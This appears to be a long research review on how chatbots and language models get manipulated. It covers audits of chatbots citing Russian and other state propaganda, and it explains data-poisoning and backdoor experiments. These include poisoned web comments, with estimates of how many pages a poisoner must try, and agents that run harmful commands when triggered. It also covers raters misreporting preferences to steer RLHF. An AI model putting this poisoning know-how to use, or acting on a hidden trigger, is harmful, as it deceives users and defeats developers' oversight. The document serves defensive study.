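In March 2025, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots repeated the network's claims. The AI Incident Database's copy of the audit lists ten chatbots and 15 false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. At the same time, NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

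Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

Only four of those 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. But about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credibility than it deserves.

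Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also object that it used obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and that it did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and they produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 supportive answers came from these five, the rate for those questions would be only 13 percent. Other possible causes are that NewsGuard classified answers differently and tested at least six more chatbots, some of which may have done badly. The five borrowed questions may have been easier than the rest of NewsGuard's questions, and developers may have changed their chatbots in the weeks after the report.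 Without NewsGuard's full data, nobody can tell how much each of these mattered.

Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters Russian disinformation, because both audits used only questions about claims already known to be false. The smaller study's 416 answers are also weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, since they all come from 13 questions, and another 13 might have given a different result.

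### Grooming and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a few pages can dominate the answers. The table shows that the citations came from narrow questions. If grooming worked, the researchers argue, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to many kinds of question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
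|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details that appear only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This matches the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which an invented concept reached far more chatbots than an existing debate did.

A data void and a grooming campaign can both help explain why a chatbot repeats a false claim, since the campaign supplied the claim and the chatbot found nothing better. Someone who publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids without planning to. A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, because honest journalists don't report on things that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Their results count mainly against the stronger claim that volume alone lets the network shape chatbots' answers on subjects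 that reputable media cover well.

A citation also doesn't prove that the network changed the answer. To measure its influence, a researcher would have to compare the chatbot's answers with and without the Pravda sites. The sites only copy other outlets' content, so if they disappeared, the original report from TASS, a Russian state news agency, would often still be available. Their leave-one-out influence could be close to zero even when a chatbot cites them. The copies would matter more where the originals are blocked, as many are in the EU, or in languages that Russian state media neglect.

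### Questions that only Kremlin-aligned sites answer

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), describes an October 2026 test that focused on data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. The table covers 128 answers from each of two models.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
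|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the contested or false claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all 128 answers that presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is the most useful for judging harm because an answer can repeat a claim in order to reject it. The two models differ a lot on this measure, although they repeated the claims equally often.

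One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media falsely reported that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that every report it could find came from Russian state media. Over eight attempts, Mistral sometimes stated that Russia had taken the village and sometimes that there was no evidence for it. Asking each question only once in an audit could therefore give a very different result from asking it several times.

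Both models presented false or contested claims as true far more often than the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, even though most of their questions were narrow too. Judging by the Volnoye example, one reason may be that battlefield claims are hard to check quickly, and for days the only reports may come from one side.

False stories about breaking news can exploit the same delay. Even when a subject such as an election is well covered, a newly invented claim about it has no reliable coverage yet. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

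### Answers to Latvian voters

The largest sample comes from *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, November 2026). The researchers worked for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research center in Riga. They collected 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian.

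The Russian figure is close to NewsGuard's 33 percent, but it measures how often sources appeared rather than how often false claims did. The assistants' answers in this study were generally factual. The main concern raised in the study is that the assistants rarely told voters that a source belonged to a state.

The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Most of the rest came from overt Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers with hostile sources also did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the hostile citations resulted mainly from the assistants' ordinary methods of choosing sources, rather than from a coordinated campaign. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence for this than the Pravda network's small share, since a network that publishes at the same rate all year would have a steady effect.

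Data voids don't explain these results well either, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Language seems to matter more. An assistant asked a question in Russian may search mostly Russian-language pages, many of them from Russia, where the state punishes dissent about the war. When the researchers asked about Sweden's 2026 election in Russian, 20.9 percent of the answers cited hostile sources, so most of the effect is not specific to Latvia. They attribute the higher Latvian figure to Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers there.

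Earlier studies also found that the wording and language of a question affect which sources chatbots cite. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. ISD found that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. ChatGPT cited them nearly three times as often in response to manipulative questions as to neutral ones, according to The Insider, so a person who already leans towards the Russian view is more likely to get Russian sources. The share of answers citing these sources reached 28.5 percent on military conscription and attitudes to NATO, but was 10 percent or less on war crimes and refugees. A study by the Policy Genome project also found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026).

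These findings suggest that Russia benefits more from its large, overt media system than from the covert network built around it. Chatbots also send readers to those outlets. Espreso reports an estimate that chatbots directed at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, though this was a small fraction of the major outlets' traffic.

### What has reached training data

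All of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about whether propaganda has changed the models' weights. DFRLab looked for evidence of this in Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages from which many training sets are built. The archive held 37 pages from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab suggests that the archive's crawler had begun to treat the site as more valuable. Links from reputable sites might have contributed. In March 2025, CheckFirst counted over 1,900 Wikipedia links to the network's sites, across 44 languages. Spammers sought such links once search engines began to favor trusted sites, but nobody has shown that they attracted this crawler.

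A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 of the network's pages would be one in 50,000. The network's share of text on a narrow topic could be much larger. DFRLab expects the pages to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text, but it could not test this.

To find out whether a model had learned such text, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave Llama the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it reproduced the rest.

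| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Article from Russia's RT about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on the Chinese Glassbridge sites | Pages without article text | No |
| Press releases linked to Glassbridge | Full text | Yes, in some cases |
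| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages | Too recent to test properly |

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Its sites load their articles using JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. The sites' paid press releases did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama reproduced some of them, including one that advertised a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. A web design choice unrelated to AI can therefore change how much an operation affects training.

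The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on that article, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long text almost exactly by chance. It doesn't show where Meta got the article, because other websites may have copied it. The Chinese press release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may not have learned it from a Glassbridge site.

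Failure to reproduce a text is harder to interpret, because the model may never have trained on the text or may have seen it too few times to memorize it. DFRLab takes the RRN result to mean that text in Common Crawl does not always reach a model. Developers do remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, but Llama may also have trained on RRN's pages only once and been unable to recite them.

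A model can also memorize an article without presenting its claims as true. A model that can continue RT's article may have been trained on many rebuttals too, and a chatbot built on it may reject the story when asked about it. DFRLab did not report testing this, and no one trained a second model without the article to see whether the article changed any answers.

DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore correct only in a limited sense. At least one large model trained on Russian state propaganda, but the audit does not show that this altered its answers. The audit also provides no evidence that any model has trained on Pravda articles, most of which appeared after Llama's data ended in December 2023. Newer models may well have trained on them, since many developers use Common Crawl. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise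 a model, but no other text in the training data contradicted those documents.

### A think tank funded by Israel

Israel is reportedly involved too, along with Russia and China. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an independent think tank, published at least 100 articles in just over a week in August 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm, Piro, runs the institute and that Israel pays for it.

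Many of the articles have questions as titles, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza, and none of the reports has a named author. One report, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), presents its own statistics on the language of popular videos. Question titles and statistics are both common in GEO, which suggests an attempt to reach chatbots, but they could also be meant to attract ordinary search traffic.

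Common Dreams reports that Piro's work is subcontracted through the French communications company Havas Media. It adds that Israel has also hired Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, to build pro-Israel websites designed to influence chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover articles when answering neutral questions in tests. The tests show that the articles can reach users, but they don't measure how often this happens.

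Unlike the Pravda network, the Hanover campaign can be traced through legal filings. US law requires people who work for foreign governments to register and submit the material they distribute, and the explainer study appears in a filing from August 7. A chatbot developer could use these filings to identify and label such sites, at least when the people behind them obey the law.

### Excluding and labeling sources

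The simplest defense is to stop a chatbot from retrieving known propaganda sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it, for only one. But the share of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, and the sample is too small to show whether the list affected agreement.

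This small trial is the closest anyone has come to measuring the sites' leave-one-out influence. It suggests that removing a claim's best-known sources may not remove the claim. Other websites reprint the same material. ISD's researchers, for example, found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished. The operators can also register new domains after a developer blocks the old ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*.

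Blocking only the Pravda network would have removed about 1 percent of the hostile citations in the Latvian study. Blocking overt state media, whose web addresses are easy to list, would have removed far more. EU law has restricted several of these outlets since 2022. However, a Reporters Without Borders investigation found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok still let users in the EU read and reproduce their content, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026).

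Blocking state outlets completely could hurt users who ask what the Russian government has announced, since they may need its own statement. GDI accepts the use of such sources if the answer names them and adds context. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral presented more claims as true than Claude, which did read them. This shows that avoiding the main state outlets is not enough, but it doesn't prove that blocking is harmful, because the models differ in other ways.

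Claude's answer about Volnoye suggests that tracing reports to their origin would work better. If 88 websites copy one TASS report, a chatbot should count them as one source. It could then tell the user that no independent source has confirmed the claim. This would work less well when several state outlets coordinate their stories without copying the text.

Alyukov and colleagues also recommend that search engines warn users about data voids and work with news organizations to fill them. Filling them could help with neglected subjects that people regularly ask about. It is less practical for invented events, because journalists can't deny in advance every false report that Russia has captured a village.

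### Filtering training data

Developers can also filter propaganda out of training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. They excluded websites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained.

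They therefore automatically sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. As far as they know, nobody had filtered a language model's training data for state propaganda in this way before.

They argue that whole topics should be deleted because Russian law makes the text one-sided. People who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison, so most of what people in Russia publish about it supports the government. Adding more Russian pages would not correct this imbalance, even if none of them came from a propaganda network.

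The method also deletes text that contradicts the government, because a Russian exile's essay against the war contains many of the same keywords as a TASS report supporting it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, for example from forum discussions. A model trained on little Russian text about the war may also depend more on what it retrieves in Russian, the language in which the Latvian study found the most state sources.

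Nobody knows yet whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for many of its languages, and they could not afford to train a second model on the unfiltered text for comparison. They warn that the model's output may still contain Russian propaganda.

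## Poisoned documents that enter training data from the open web

Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to make the model behave as the poisoner wants. The propaganda found in Common Crawl proves that text from a hostile source can get into training data, but it doesn't show how much of it a poisoner would need. Researchers have studied how much is needed by poisoning training data themselves and measuring the effect on the models.

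### How many documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but not with 100.

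Earlier studies had assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a big model would mean an impractically large number of documents. In these experiments, the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked on both. They made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

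One likely reason is that the training data contains no other text to counteract the poison. In the résumé experiments by Hardt and colleagues, a small group could control a model's answers because almost nobody else used their symbol. If a trigger phrase is equally rare, adding clean text does little to weaken its link to the gibberish. The finding therefore applies less to propaganda on well-covered subjects.

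Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. It is also unclear whether teaching a model more complicated behavior takes more poisoned documents, and whether the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents directly into the training set, whereas documents on the open web have to be collected by a crawler and pass several filters.

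### From a public comment to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would reach a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

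= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The researchers found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies of these pages with their own text, then processed the copies with tools that developers of open models use. The software that extracts text from a page's code kept 71.9 percent of the comments. A filter based on features such as length and repetition then kept 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the pages that remained, so 5.5 percent of the pages passed all three filters.

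The resulting inclusion rate is about 0.13 percent, so a poisoner who wanted 250 comments in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these pages would have no comments, and only about 6,000 attempts would lead to a posted comment. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone who automates the posting.

The real number of attempts could be much higher. The estimate assumes that a stranger can post on any page with comments, but in a separate count, only 23 percent of such pages accepted comments without an account. If the poisoner can't post on the others, the inclusion rate drops to about 0.03 percent and the poisoner has to try more than 800,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments.

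The target of 250 may also be too low. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged about 38 words. This means 250 comments would contain only a few percent as much text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to create a backdoor.

However, the filters do little to distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones. They accept or reject whole pages, so a comment passes or fails with the article above it. Pages passed 7.2 percent of the time with their original comments and 5.5 percent with the poisoned ones, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

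Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in only 1.2 percent of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Rephrasing would therefore remove most of the poison that Souly and colleagues tested, but leave most ordinary-looking false claims.

Graf and colleagues examined advertisements as another possible way to place text on many pages. They found no text ads in more than a million ad slots from Common Crawl, because the ads load through JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run. When they tried a crawler that does run JavaScript, most of the ads loaded in separate frames that text extraction could not read, and none of the text it did extract came from an advertiser.

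Developers could remove all comments before training, which would be simplest but would lose useful material such as readers' corrections. They could also filter comments separately from the main text, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Site owners can help by requiring accounts to comment. The publishing software WordPress runs 85 percent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

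### What poisoned comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes on web text that included comments favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The comments made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The researchers then instruction-tuned each model by training it further on example conversations, none of which were poisoned.

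The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favoring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. Unpoisoned models favored the promoted company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models favored it.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
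|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The remaining two or three points in the largest model could be due to chance, because the test used only 20 new questions per pair of companies.

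Before tuning, the lowest poison rate had a larger effect on larger models. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at the same rate its training data contained 20 times as much poison.

The comments in the table were written as conversations between a user and an assistant, which developers could easily filter out. Comments without the user and assistant labels shifted the models almost as much before tuning, but had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning. This suggests that the effects of comments that are harder to detect may also be easier to remove through tuning, at least for a mild preference between two brands.

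### A backdoor that survived further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command when its instructions contained certain text.

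The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) issued the harmful command at least once for 13.1 percent of the prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

These percentages are higher than the chance of harm in any single attempt. The training data also contained about half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document result. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest model issued the command for 1.4 percent of the prompts. A backdoor like this may therefore need far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

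The difference from the brand experiment may come from what the later training covered. Training on ordinary conversations can make a general preference more neutral, but it doesn't correct the response to a trigger that never appears in them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models, amounts of poison and measures of success. If the explanation is right, larger models may be less vulnerable to biased comments but more vulnerable to backdoors.

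### What payment and feedback change

A poisoner on the open web currently gets little feedback. Graf and colleagues tested whether feedback from public filters would help. An AI model revised comments over several rounds using information about which ones the filters had removed, but the share that passed the filters did not rise significantly.

A report of measured influence could tell contributors whether a model was trained on their data and which outputs the data affected. Someone who submitted different versions of a text could see which one worked and submit more like it before the next training run. A developer could limit this by reporting only a total for each contributor, but then honest contributors would find it harder to check their pay.

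Contributors can also get some feedback without the developer's help. *Winter Soldier* (2025) presents a way for data owners to find out whether a language model was trained on their data. The owner adds specially made text, less than 0.005 percent of the data, and later checks whether the model has learned a secret sequence. The sequence never appears in the training text, so a developer can't find it by searching. The method is meant to protect owners, but a poisoner could use it to confirm that a developer had used their data.

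Payment also attracts suppliers the developer doesn't know. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list outside data vendors as one source of poisoned training data. Developers can't easily inspect the data first in markets that keep it private until the sale. *SecDVA* (2026), which presents a valuation method for such markets, warns that a seller might submit duplicated or poisoned data to inflate the data's value.

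In the simulated gradient markets that Song studied, malicious sellers planted backdoors, and the market could pay them even while the model's accuracy stayed stable. The problem grew over time as underpaid honest sellers left. It was also worse when honest sellers added noise to protect privacy, because the filters misclassified the noise as contamination.

Paying for data helps defenders in one way, because a seller needs an account and somewhere to receive the money. These give investigators more leads than an anonymous comment does, although a poisoner can use a shell company.

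### Why a test score can miss a backdoor

Paying only for data that improves the model can keep out poison that is just crude noise, such as shuffled labels. Wrong labels tend to cause mistakes on ordinary test questions, so they lower the model's accuracy and the supplier's pay. *CS-Shapley* (2022) tests valuation methods by shuffling the labels of 20 percent of the training examples and checking whether those examples get low values.

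A backdoor affects accuracy only on questions that contain its trigger. Suppose a supplier's data contains useful text and a backdoor. Its effect on accuracy is

change = (1 − q) × b − q × h

where q is the share of test questions that contain the trigger, b is the gain on the other questions, and h is the loss on questions with the trigger. Let b be 1 percentage point and h be 90. If 2 percent of the questions contained the trigger, accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points and the supplier would be penalized. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so q is probably zero, and the supplier gets full credit for the 1-point gain.

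Calculating Data Shapley more accurately wouldn't help, because a backdoor that the test never triggers doesn't change the score.

In the agent experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks before further training, and the clean model scored 58.3 percent. A developer who paid according to this score would have had no reason to penalize the poisoner. Zhao and colleagues explain that large neural networks have enough capacity to memorize poisoned examples without doing much worse on ordinary ones.

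Other changes to the test set also affect data values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that adding noise to the test data pushed Shapley values towards zero, even though the training data had not changed. A low value may therefore result from a poor test set rather than poor training data.

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) values data without training a model, by measuring how closely the data resembles a trusted reference set. In the paper's tests, this method found backdoors and mislabeled examples better than earlier valuation methods. It should work best when the poisoned data looks unusual, because a false claim in ordinary prose might resemble the reference text as closely as a true one.

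### Tracing harmful behavior to its source

Attribution is more useful to defenders once they have seen the model misbehave. They can then look for the data that made a particular harmful output more likely, instead of checking whether the data improved accuracy.

In results so far, how well influence scores identify poisoned examples depends heavily on the method. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chatbots of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of which carried a backdoor. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on outputs that the backdoor had caused. Under standard gradient-based methods, only 3 to 10 percent of the 100 top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with the 5 percent expected from a random selection. Their own method, RepT, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples instead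 of the gradients of its weights, reached nearly 100 percent.

When the poison consisted of openly harmful answers, the best gradient-based method did better, at 43 to 56 percent. It seems to have done worse on the backdoor because the poisoned examples looked so similar to the clean ones.

Subtle bias is harder to find. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama 3.1 8B. Their method ranked more than 60 percent of these examples in the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44 percent for an earlier method. Deleting that fifth would still leave almost 20 of them. They also point out that ordinary influence scores can change a lot between training runs, so an example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next.

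A developer can use influence scores to shortlist training examples for closer inspection. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarize text. It selects the 20 percent of examples with the largest influence, then checks their meaning for signs of poison, such as a negative summary of a positive document. This takes less work than checking every example, but it misses any poison outside the shortlist.

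Attribution can also help detect a backdoor while a model is in use. On fine-tuned language models, the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was nearly perfect, while two detectors that looked for unusual internal activity did little better than chance.

Attribution can sometimes find a cause that looks unrelated to the harm. Models fine-tuned on insecure code may start to give harmful answers about other subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of secure and insecure code examples with the gradients of these harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4 percent of the time for a Qwen model. Chance would give 50 percent, so the Qwen result is much too weak to justify blaming a particular supplier.

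Using such scores to clean a data set is easier. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors and removed the 20 percent whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success of an automated attack on safeguards by up to 22 percent and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

All of these language model tests used fine-tuning data, and poison would be much harder to find in pretraining data. Suppose a training set has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector finds all the poison but wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000. It would flag 260,000 clean documents, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. The developer could delete every flagged document and lose only 0.1 percent of the data, but it could not fairly accuse the documents' owners or refuse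 to pay them.

Tracing also has to start from a harmful output, and a backdoor may not produce one until somebody uses the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them, which doesn't require knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned documents. Such checks wouldn't help with a chatbot that slightly favors one company, because each of its answers could look reasonable.

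## Raters and users who misreport their preferences

After pretraining, developers shape a chatbot partly by collecting judgments of its answers from paid raters and from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. A rater or user who wants to change the chatbot can report a preference they don't have, without altering any data. This is hard to catch because there is no correct answer to check a preference against.

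### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict their choices. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers X to Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

If answer X scores one point more than answer Y, raters should choose X about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons (DPO) or on single up and down votes (KTO).

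Suppose that raters A, B and C want a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and each prefers a setting closer to their own ideal. If the developer uses the mean of their reports, honest reports produce a setting of 5. C can raise this to 5.33 by reporting 10. If A and B also misreport strategically, both end up reporting 1, and the mean is 4. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, but the developer can no longer tell that A and B want different things.

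If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 and nobody has a reason to lie. If C reported 10, the middle report would still be 4, and C could change the result only by reporting less than 4, which would move it further from 9. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so the result is 4 whether C wants 5 or 10. The incentive to be honest also depends on each person having only one account. If C opens two more accounts and reports 9 from all three, the median becomes 9.

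Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they can only choose one answer or the other. Someone who slightly prefers blunt answers might honestly choose them 60 percent of the time, but could choose them every time instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters can manipulate standard RLHF by misreporting how strong their preferences are, because the trained model depends on how often they choose each answer.

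Raters can also gain by lying about an answer that has no chance of winning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the number of comparisons it wins. Suppose three raters rank three answers Y, X, Z from best to worst, and two raters rank them X, Y, Z. Y wins 8 comparisons and X wins 7. If the two raters who prefer X claim that Z is better than Y, Y drops to 6 and X ranks first.

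### The price of preventing manipulation

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about how the final model behaves. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

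One of their examples has two raters and two possible styles of answer. Suppose A cares only about humor and B only about caution. Style X has 0.5 of each, while style Y has 0.75 of humor and no caution. If both raters are honest, the method picks X, which gives them a total benefit of 1. If A pretends to dislike caution as much as B likes it, B's preference cancels out and the method picks Y. A's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and B's falls from 0.5 to zero.

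In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care a lot about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, and so outweighing everyone else's real preferences.

Preventing all manipulation can also lead to worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater may please nobody else, and the two options may both be bad.

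Their alternative allows a small incentive to lie. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it tests each possible model against all the medians that fit the data and chooses the one with the best worst-case result. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater therefore roughly halves the possible gain. The model also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided comparisons grow fast enough.

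This method escapes the 1/k limit only under two extra assumptions: a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is doubtful for chatbots, since making a chatbot more cautious often makes it less helpful. The results are also theoretical, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

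### Charging for influence and rewarding accuracy

Another way to discourage lying is to charge people for the effect of their reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, that share the cost of one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer trains the model that maximizes the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite answers.

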